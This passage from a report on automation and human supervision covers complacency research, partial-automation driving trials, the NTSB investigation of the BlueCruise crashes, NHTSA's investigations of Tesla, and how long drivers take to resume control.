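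The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments that compared a machine that only supplied or interpreted information with one that also selected an action, where the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A plausible explanation is that people need some understanding of the situation to choose an action, and lose that understanding when they no longer choose. But the figure appears to rest on only two experiments, because the others that made this comparison seem not to have measured manual performance after a breakdown. The result is weak evidence for a threshold at the point where the machine starts selecting actions, but it is a reason to look for one.

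### The dispute over realistic workplaces

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. These four do not show the same pattern. Airline pilots in a realistic simulator performed better with more automation while it worked. In a study of military personnel, routine performance was worse with more automation, and the other two studies found no effect. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured how well people worked manually after the automation failed, and the degree of automation made no difference. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may help predict performance in simple work, but see little basis for applying it to complex workplaces.

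They also doubt that real systems can be ranked by degree of automation. They report that several airlines had policies defining ranked levels of automation for their pilots but later dropped them. Pilots switch an aircraft's automatic functions on and off in many combinations, and it is often unclear which combination is more automated.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then reported a test in which licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The predicted effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

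Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- The computer that assisted the crews never failed. What failed was a valve in the plant, and the computer was there to help with such faults.
- The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators' own ratings did show the predicted trend, with more automation leaving them feeling further out of the loop.
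- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance, so it could not test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open.

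The objection about the valve matters most to the question of whether people stop watching automation. The simulator study suggests that a working computer can help a professional crew deal with a fault in the plant, but it does not show whether the crew would have noticed if the computer had given them the wrong procedure. The meta-analysis provides hardly any evidence about professionals in that situation either. Support for the view that experts become complacent comes mainly from the work that Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed.

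Results on partly automated cars are also mixed. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road and others did not.

### How much watching is enough

A person who misses a failure may still have been watching as much as she should. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers can call somebody complacent only if she checks less often than an ideal observer would. Even an ideal observer will miss some failures, because she can't look at everything all the time.

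A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that each check of a machine costs *c* in time and effort, that the machine fails λ times an hour on average, and that a failure does harm worth *K* for every hour it goes unnoticed. If a supervisor checks once every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is then:

cost = *c*/*T* + λ*KT*/2

The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the harm from unnoticed failures. The total is lowest when:

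*T* = √(2*c*/λ*K*)

If engineers make the machine fail 100 times less often, the best interval between checks becomes 10 times as long, so even an ideal supervisor, who is not complacent, will take 10 times as long on average to notice a failure. The total harm from unnoticed failures still falls to a tenth because there are far fewer of them. The model suits a slow industrial process better than a car, where a failure can do all its harm within a second or two.

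Late detection is therefore poor evidence of complacency unless researchers also know how often the person should have checked. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates this for a flight simulation with one automated task. In that task, unlike in the simple model, the best pattern of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied their calculation to data from an earlier experiment, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than others, which fits complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it worse. Some of the poor monitoring may have occurred because people were still learning to divide their attention.

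Moray and Inagaki's standard improves the concept of complacency but does not do away with it. This report defines complacency as monitoring a system less than its possible failures warrant, which already includes such a standard. The standard is hard to apply outside the laboratory, where nobody knows exactly how often a new system will fail or how much harm each failure will do.

### Whether "complacency" explains anything

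Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make the more basic objection that complacency is a "folk model", an everyday notion that sounds like a scientific explanation. They argue that it replaces one label with another without breaking the problem down into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

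The first two charges are easiest to see in an accident investigation. Suppose an investigator concludes that a pilot missed a fault because of complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is that the pilot missed the fault, the explanation is circular. Dekker repeated this criticism in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, arguing that Parasuraman and Manzey's model is circular because it connects complacency with attention and a loss of situation awareness.

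Attempts to measure complacency as a personality trait give the critics some support. Gawron describes a study in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation, meant to measure their potential for complacency. High scorers were worse at monitoring an automated system, as expected, but they were also worse at a manual tracking task. Scores correlated with how easily the students got bored (0.60) and how often they made everyday slips such as failing to notice signposts (0.71). The questionnaire may have measured a general tendency to lose concentration rather than complacency about automation.

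The criticism has less force against the 1993 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues changed the automation and observed what happened to detection. If people had missed just as many failures when the automation's reliability varied, or when they had nothing else to do, the results would have counted against the divided-attention explanation. Calling the result "complacency" adds little and unhelpfully suggests a fault of character. Without the word, one could still predict that people with competing tasks will miss more failures of an automated system that behaves consistently.

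Investigators can avoid circular reasoning by looking for evidence of poor monitoring other than the accident itself. In the Changan crash, the driver's hands were off the wheel for 13 seconds. This is evidence of that kind, though it does not show where the driver was looking or why.

### When a more reliable system is less safe

In 2017 the engineer Mica Endsley called this problem the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what is going on and be able to take over when needed. Bainbridge had similarly ended her discussion of training by suggesting that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training their operators.

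Despite the conundrum, better automation can reduce accidents. The number of accidents depends on how often the machine fails and how often people catch its failures, so safety improves if failures become rarer faster than people become worse at catching them.

Take two hypothetical systems, each of which faces 10,000 demanding situations:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
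| Failures that people catch | 95 | 4 |
| Uncaught failures | 5 | 6 |

System B fails a tenth as often as System A, but it is slightly less safe because people catch 95 percent of A's failures and only 40 percent of B's.

To state this generally, let *f* be a system's failure rate and *d* the share of its failures that people catch. The share they miss is 1 − *d*, so the rate of uncaught failures is *f*(1 − *d*). System B is safer than System A if:

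*f*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>B</sub>) < *f*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>A</sub>)

In the example, the left side is 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006 and the right side is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so B fails the test. It would pass if people caught more than half of its failures.

The result depends heavily on how good people were at supervising the older system. Suppose that they had caught only 80 of A's 100 failures, leaving 20 uncaught. B fails only 10 times in total, so it could not be worse than A even if everybody supervising it were asleep. In general, B cannot be worse if its total failure rate is no higher than A's rate of uncaught failures:

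*f*<sub>B</sub> ≤ *f*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>A</sub>)

Because B fails a tenth as often as A, it can be worse only if people caught more than 90 percent of A's failures. In the original example, a third system that failed only 4 times in 10,000 situations would be safer without a supervisor than A is with one. The risky systems are the ones that still need supervision but fail so rarely that people stop watching.

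People can catch a smaller share of failures without watching less closely if engineers have fixed the obvious failures first. Suppose that B's 10 failures are the 5 that people missed with A and 5 of the 95 that they caught. If people watched B as closely as A, they would catch 5 of the 10. Their success rate would fall from 95 to 50 percent, and the two systems would be equally safe. The sixth uncaught failure in the example needs another explanation, such as reduced attention or a kind of failure that A did not have.

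The calculation also treats every uncaught failure as equally harmful. If B's remaining failures are more serious than A's, each side of the condition must include the average harm per uncaught failure, and B needs a correspondingly lower rate to cause less harm overall.

Finding out which system is safer would take a long time. Chance could easily reverse the order when one system has five uncaught failures in 10,000 situations and the other has six. If those were the true rates, each system would have to face roughly 400,000 situations before the difference was likely to stand out from chance, and by then the manufacturer might have changed the software many times.

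## How drivers behave when the car steers itself

Much of the research on complacency took place in simulators, but partial automation has since given ordinary drivers a similar monitoring task on public roads. Researchers can now record drivers' behavior over weeks of normal trips. After a crash, investigators can sometimes use data stored in the car to determine where the driver was looking in the few seconds before it.

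### Two month-long trials on public roads

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, ran two trials with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

In the Volvo trial, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control (keeping a set speed and a gap to the car in front) with continuous steering along the centre of the lane. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared driving with Pilot Assist, with adaptive cruise control alone, and by hand. It estimated the odds that a driver was looking at and handling something else, such as a phone or food, or had both hands off the wheel. It also compared the first two weeks with the last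 two.

The car's software changed twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups:

| Group | Drivers | Software | Distraction while using Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Original | Higher in the second two weeks than in the first |
| B | 10 | Updated lane centring | Higher in the second two weeks than in the first |
| C | 9 | Updated lane centring and attention reminders | High from the start, at more than 30 percent of the time |

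All three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Groups A and B fit the view that complacency grows while a machine performs well. Group C does not show this growth, because its members were already very distracted in the first two weeks.

The trial cannot show whether the newer attention reminders helped, because recruitment changed at the same time. The result for group C, which had the reminders, looks bad for them, but after group B the researchers enrolled only people who did a lot of highway driving, which is where Pilot Assist works best. Reagan and colleagues suggest that so much driving in easy conditions may have made these people relax sooner.

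The drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. A driver who wants to answer a message may turn it on for that reason, in which case part of the difference comes from when people use automation rather than how it affects them. The automation may have made her safer if she would have answered the message anyway, but it added a risk if she answered only because the car was steering.

In the other trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Its Autopilot system monitored attention only through a sensor that measured turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, the car displayed a reminder, which the driver could clear by nudging the wheel, tapping the indicator stalk or turning a dial. Otherwise the warnings became more insistent until the car slowed to a stop, and Autopilot stayed off for the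 rest of the trip.

The 14 drivers covered a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Over the month their behaviour changed in two ways that seem to conflict:

- The rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 percent from the first week to the fourth.
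- The rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 percent.

The drivers let the reminders appear more often and got better at clearing them. During a reminder, and in the ten seconds before and after it, they increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go of the wheel sooner once the reminder had stopped. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers will nudge the wheel if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

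However, the warnings are a poor measure of inattention. About half were false alarms, given when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers who moved the wheel enough could also avoid warnings without watching the road.

Both samples are very small. The 3,858 warnings came from the same 14 people, so one driver can skew the results. A single person accounted for 12 of the 16 times that Autopilot locked a driver out. The equipment has also changed since the trials, and since 2024 Tesla has relied mainly on a camera that tracks the driver's face and eyes, according to the technology site Digital Trends. The trials are good evidence that some drivers adapt to a monitoring system instead of watching the road, but weak evidence of how many do so in current cars.

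### The two BlueCruise crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two collisions eight days apart in 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at over 70 mph (about 115 km/h). Both drivers were using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera tracks their eyes. According to the cars' records, neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact.

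| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Local time | 9:48 p.m. | 3:16 a.m. |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Deaths | The driver of the stationary car | The drivers of two stationary cars |
| Time for which the road gave a clear view | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds, if no traffic was in the way |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
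| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | 1 second on the road, in three glances | On the windscreen throughout |
| Alcohol | Police saw no sign of it in the Ford driver | Ford driver's estimated level was 0.14–0.19 g/dL; the legal standard is 0.08 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on his car's central screen. In the five seconds before he hit a stopped car, he looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. He told police afterwards, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The road was lit, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to miss the stopped car. Investigators could not establish why it had stopped, but its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may have been the reason.

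In Philadelphia, a car had broken down in the left lane and another driver had pulled up behind it to help. The Ford's camera recorded its driver looking ahead, but a still image from two seconds before the impact shows her holding a dark, phone-like object near the top of the steering wheel. She was probably using a phone, but this is not proven, because phone records show no call or text at that moment and neither the NTSB nor the police could examine the phone. She had been drinking, and tests also found cannabis in her blood. At 45 mph, she would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds instead of five. A car in front of her swerved around the stationary cars and may have hidden them until late, but the Ford's record of the traffic ahead starts only two seconds before impact.

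NTSB attributes the driver's distraction in both crashes partly to overreliance on automation. The case for this is stronger in San Antonio, where the driver was apparently sober, had bought the car new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone, and might have crashed any car. BlueCruise did contribute to that crash by holding the car at over 70 mph through a 45 mph zone. Ford had a function that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. NTSB lists Ford's failure to integrate this function properly as a contributing cause.

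The San Antonio gaze record is direct evidence of poor monitoring, but it does not show that BlueCruise was the cause, because people also look at navigation screens when they drive by hand. The Volvo trial compared automated with manual driving and found more distraction with the automation on.

### What Ford told investigators

Ford explained that the cars' failure to brake was partly by design. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control does not slow down for an object the sensors have never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stationary car, and Ford wanted to avoid sudden, needless braking in fast traffic. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule.

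Automatic emergency braking is a separate system with no such cut-off, but Ford said it would not expect the current generation to recognise a stationary car at night at highway speed. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact with a confidence score of 0, and emergency braking required a score of 5.

A driver on an empty highway at night therefore had to watch for a hazard that BlueCruise was unlikely to handle, though she had little reason to expect one. Experience would not have taught her about this weakness either, because she could drive for years with BlueCruise slowing smoothly behind moving traffic before she approached a stationary car at full speed.

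Better automation could remove some of this burden. From September 2029, a US standard will require emergency braking on most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and at least to activate at up to 90 mph, including in the dark. NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would slow to about 39 mph before impact if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76 percent at 74 mph and under 1 percent at 39 mph.

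### How the monitoring system missed the inattention

Driver monitoring systems have to infer attention from something they can measure. Older systems used steering force, which is a poor indicator of attention. Before a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

BlueCruise used a camera, which gives more direct evidence. If the driver looked away from the road for five straight seconds, the car alerted her. If she did not look back, the alerts became more urgent, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or stopped. But in most situations, a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

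In San Antonio, every glance at the road restarted the alert timer. In the last five seconds, the driver never looked at the screen for more than 1.6 seconds at a time, which is within the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends to designers of in-car devices. The system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would have her eyes off the road 96 percent of the time and, at 75 mph, would travel about 160 metres between glances.

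A 0.2-second glance is far too short to be useful on a quiet road. The NTSB cites an experiment in which people watched very brief clips of driving. When only 1 percent of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57 percent of the time. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

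In Philadelphia, the problem was instead that the system could not detect an object blocking the driver's view. Investigators put a volunteer in the same model of car, matched his posture to the driver's, and had him look at a phone he held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen whether the phone was upright or sideways. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it cannot see an object between the wheel and the windscreen, though it tracked his gaze accurately enough to detect when he looked just below the windscreen.

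Euro NCAP, a programme that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings:

| | BlueCruise in the crashed cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted; limit of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
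| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver might have exceeded the 10-second limit. The NTSB says he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. That figure is slightly too high, because the first of his two alerts came 29 seconds before the crash, so the look that triggered it began at least 34 seconds before, outside the 30-second window. He still looked away for at least 10 of the last 30 seconds. It is uncertain whether a European-style system would have warned him again, because a two-second look at the road would have restarted the count and there is no detailed gaze record for most of that half-minute.

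Another warning might not have saved him. The two alerts he received evidently got him to look up, but he went back to the screen each time.

### Drivers who see the hazard and still do not act

In a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, some drivers with their eyes on the road still hit the object in front of them, a failure that even a perfect record of gaze would not reveal. The NTSB cites the study as evidence that a driver can notice a hazard and wait for the car to respond to it.

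The driver misjudged what the car would do, but she may have been watching closely, so this is not complacency as defined earlier. The mistake is easy to make because a partly automated car normally does brake for the vehicle in front, though perhaps later than she would have. For a moment, a car that is about to brake late looks the same as one that will not brake at all. At 75 mph, each second she waits to find out brings her 33 metres closer to the vehicle in front.

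Drivers' expectations also vary by car manufacturer. IIHS surveyed owners of partly automated cars from three manufacturers. All the systems required supervision, but the share of owners who were comfortable treating them as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable with this also reported doing more things unrelated to driving while at the wheel. A camera that checks only where drivers look cannot correct a mistaken belief that the car can drive itself.

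### NHTSA's investigations of Tesla and Comma.ai

Unlike NTSB, NHTSA can require recalls. Its investigations of Tesla concern two products: Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is also a Level 2 system. Digital Trends gives this chronology:

| Date | Subject | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | NHTSA investigates Autopilot crashes into stopped emergency vehicles, beginning with 11 cases | About 765,000 |
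| December 2023 | Tesla recalls cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse | 2,031,220 |
| April 2024 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall remedy was adequate | Not given |
| October 2025 | NHTSA investigates traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, after more than 50 reports | 2.88 million |
| March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades an investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, after nine crashes, one of them fatal | 3,203,754 |

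The vehicle counts are the number of cars that had the feature, not the number that crashed. Only the first three entries are mainly about drivers who rely on the system too much. The investigation of traffic violations is about the car's own behavior, and the one on visibility is about whether the car detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis in 2023 but carried out the recall. The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent and could suspend automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA opened its inquiry into the remedy, it cited crashes in cars that already had the update. Those crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but finding out whether it reduced the problem would require comparing crash rates before and after the update.

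In September 2026 NHTSA also began to investigate Comma.ai, which sells a device that adds automated steering and speed control to cars people already own. TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that over 30,000 vehicles have the device and that it is compatible with over 350 models. NHTSA knows of five crashes that reportedly involved Comma's products, two of which reportedly killed three people. In some of the crashes, the car hit a stopped or slow-moving vehicle in its own lane, as the Fords did. Opening an investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect, and the reports do not establish what the device was doing. NTSB's main proposal, to require better monitoring in new cars, might not cover devices that owners install later.

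### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit the back of a parked patrol car. The California Highway Patrol had closed lanes there after an earlier fatal crash. According to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, two officers standing behind the patrol car ran out of the way. Two more inside it were seriously injured but left the hospital the next day. Investigators said the 22-year-old driver was not drunk. He told them he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on.

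That statement is the main evidence so far that the system was involved. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not independently confirmed that it was active when the car crashed, and that the Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version. The car's data logs may show whether it was active. The driver had an obvious motive to blame the software after hitting a police car, although he admitted to being asleep.

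If his account is accurate, both the driving system and the monitoring system failed, since the camera is supposed to detect when a driver has stopped watching. According to Tesla's owner's manual, camera monitoring does not activate in poor light or when something covers the camera or hides the driver's eyes. Nobody has established whether any of these conditions mattered in Fairfield.

### Crash rates with and without partial automation

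Crash investigations only examine crashes that happened, so they cannot show how many partial automation prevents. A car that stays in its lane and keeps its distance from other cars might avoid many of the small errors people make when steering by hand. The trials do not show this either, because they measured distraction, not crashes. A distracted driver may still be safer in a car that steers itself than in one that does not.

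Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2024) compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After allowing for other differences, such as headlight quality, she did not find a lower crash rate in the partly automated cars. NTSB contrasts this with emergency braking and collision warnings, which research has shown to reduce crashes. IIHS concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience.

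This result counts against claims of a large safety benefit, but does not show that partial automation is harmful. It would also be hard for such a comparison to detect an effect in either direction, because owners do not have the system on all the time. Let *s* be the share of miles that they drive with it on, and let *r* be the crash rate with the system on divided by the rate with it off. If all miles are otherwise equally risky, the overall crash rate of these cars, relative to cars without the system, is:

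relative crash rate = (1 − *s*) + *sr*

If owners use the system for a tenth of their miles, halving the crash rate while it is on would lower their overall rate by only 5 percent, and increasing it by half would raise the overall rate by the same amount. A study would need a great many cars to distinguish either change from no effect. The cars in Cicchino's study were also from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may perform differently.

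Manufacturers can avoid the problem of dilution by counting only the miles driven with the system on, but a favourable figure is then easy to misread. Suppose that people who drive by hand have one crash per million miles on motorways and four per million in cities, and drive equally far on both. Their average is 2.5. A system that makes no difference to safety, and that owners use only on motorways, will have one crash per million miles. It will appear to prevent 60 percent of crashes if it is compared with the average for all manual driving. Newer cars and more careful owners can also make a system look safer than it is.

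Even a fair comparison of crash rates measures the car and driver together. Each crash that a driver prevents by catching the system's mistake improves the system's record. A low crash rate with supervision is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if people stopped supervising.

Official crash counts do not allow a fair comparison between manufacturers. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total. Ford had reported 35, and nine manufacturers fewer than 10 each. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, which is how it learned of 83 percent of its incidents. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether the airbags had gone off. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later,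 when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB contacted the company.

A manufacturer with few crash reports may have safe cars, or it may not know about its crashes. In 2017, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report both crashes and the miles driven with these systems on. Without the mileage, nobody outside the companies can calculate crash rates.

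### Whether better monitoring keeps drivers attentive

The Tesla trial offers some support for monitoring. Alexandra Mueller, who led it, concluded that escalating reminders are "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", and the fall in escalated warnings supports her conclusion. But drivers learn to do whatever stops the warning, even if that is only nudging the wheel. A system that accepted only a sustained look at the road would at least give them useful practice in watching it.

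For this reason, NTSB asked NHTSA to require, and Ford to build into its new vehicles, monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and times its alerts to keep glances away short. NTSB regards Ford's camera as an improvement on steering sensors alone, and cites the European requirements as proof that stricter monitoring is technically possible, though they don't yet prove that it prevents crashes. NTSB describes monitoring as only one approach, and considers designing the automation to keep drivers involved a stronger one.

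Stricter monitoring also gives the car authority over whether a driver may keep using the automation, so that she stays able to use her own authority over the driving. A BlueCruise driver can brake or steer at any moment, but if she ignores the alerts, the car will slow down even against her wishes. Autopilot could lock a driver out until the next trip. A driver who wants help staying attentive may welcome such limits, much as a person who worries about her drinking may welcome an ignition lock. Others will look for a way round them. Digital Trends describes reports of Tesla owners who fooled the camera with plastic dolls' heads.

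Europe may provide a better test of distraction warnings, which the European Union has required in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The requirement applies whether the driver or the automation is steering. If the warnings work, crashes involving distraction should be less common in cars that have them than in similar cars sold shortly before. Researchers will still have to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of better emergency braking, which many of the same cars also have.

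## What happens when a car asks its driver to take over

A Level 3 driver may read or watch a film while the car drives, so she isn't being complacent if she misses a hazard. Her one duty is to take over when the car alerts her. Safety depends on how long she needs to take over, how well she drives in the first few seconds afterwards, and what the car does if she fails to respond.

### The steps of a takeover

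Suppose that a driver is reading on a tablet when the alert sounds. She then has to do six things, in roughly this order:

1. Notice the alert and recognise what it means.
2. Look up at the road.
3. Put down the tablet and move her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals.
4. Work out what is around the car and what is likely to happen next.
5. Choose a manoeuvre, such as braking or changing lanes, and begin it.
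6. Steady the car and carry on driving.

The steps overlap, but drivers usually touch the controls before they understand the scene. The alert alone is enough to make a driver reach for the wheel, and the movement is much the same whatever lies ahead. To understand the traffic, she has to check several lanes and mirrors and watch other vehicles long enough to judge their speed. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready did not change significantly between situations, and suggest that the movement is largely a reflex. A sensor that detects hands on the wheel therefore cannot show that the driver understands the scene.

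Researchers usually measure "takeover time", which runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate action. Many count an action as deliberate if it turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. A driver may do this before she understands the situation, for example by braking to give herself time to think. Takeover time also ends before the sixth step, so it does not measure how good the manoeuvre was.

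### Five seconds' warning or seven

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, tested two warning times in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees rode at 120 km/h (75 mph) while doing a visual search task on a screen. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, an alert sounded and the car in front swerved, revealing an accident in their lane. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit it, and half had 7. A separate group drove manually and encountered the same accident without an alert.

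| | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed after automated driving | 15 | 13 |
| Average time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Peak acceleration combines braking and swerving, so a high figure means a violent manoeuvre. Drivers given the longer warning reacted later but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Gold and colleagues concluded that a shorter warning makes people respond faster but generally worse. Drivers given 5 seconds checked their mirrors and blind spot less often, and three of them stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. However, the difference in peak acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically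 significant.

The contrast with manual driving was clearer. People who had been riding in the automated car braked or swerved two to three times as hard as people who had been driving. Those with 7 seconds' warning had more time left to act than the manual drivers with 5 seconds, but still braked or swerved about twice as hard. They seem to have lacked knowledge of the traffic more than time to move the controls. Most did not look over their shoulder before changing lanes, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

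These groups were small, and the 5-second manual group had only five people. Most participants were also young, with an average age of about 27.

### Takeovers without time pressure

A car can often request a takeover well in advance, for instance when its motorway exit is coming up. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied such requests with 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to resume control. They took longer to do so when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

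Takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The slowest driver may not have needed 25.7 seconds, since nothing forced her to hurry. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice that designers plan for the whole range of times, not only the average.

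### What lengthens a takeover

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. To find out what affects the time, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study:

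| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and unoccupied* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby, compared with none* | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Alert, compared with no alert | −0.58 s |
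| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound, compared with a visual alert only* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

A longer takeover time is not always worse, because drivers who have more time tend to use it, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. In one study, people who saw a 60-second countdown took over after almost 20 seconds on average. But a driver holding a phone takes a second longer because she has to get rid of it first. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if a takeover could be urgent.

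Times that sound short correspond to long distances on a motorway. A car travelling at 75 mph covers 33.5 metres every second:

| Time | Distance at 75 mph |
|---|---|
| 1.9 s, the fastest unhurried takeover | 64 m |
| 2.72 s, the average in the meta-analysis | 91 m |
| 7 s, the longer warning in the BMW simulator | 235 m |
| 25.7 s, the slowest unhurried takeover | 861 m |

An average also gives little information about the drivers most likely to crash. Suppose that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. In a million takeovers, about 21,000 drivers would not have acted after 7 seconds, and about 2,700 would not have after 10. The real tail could be longer, because the studies left participants who never responded out of the average, and a sleeping driver might not respond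 to any alert.

### Drowsy drivers, long journeys and the limits of simulators

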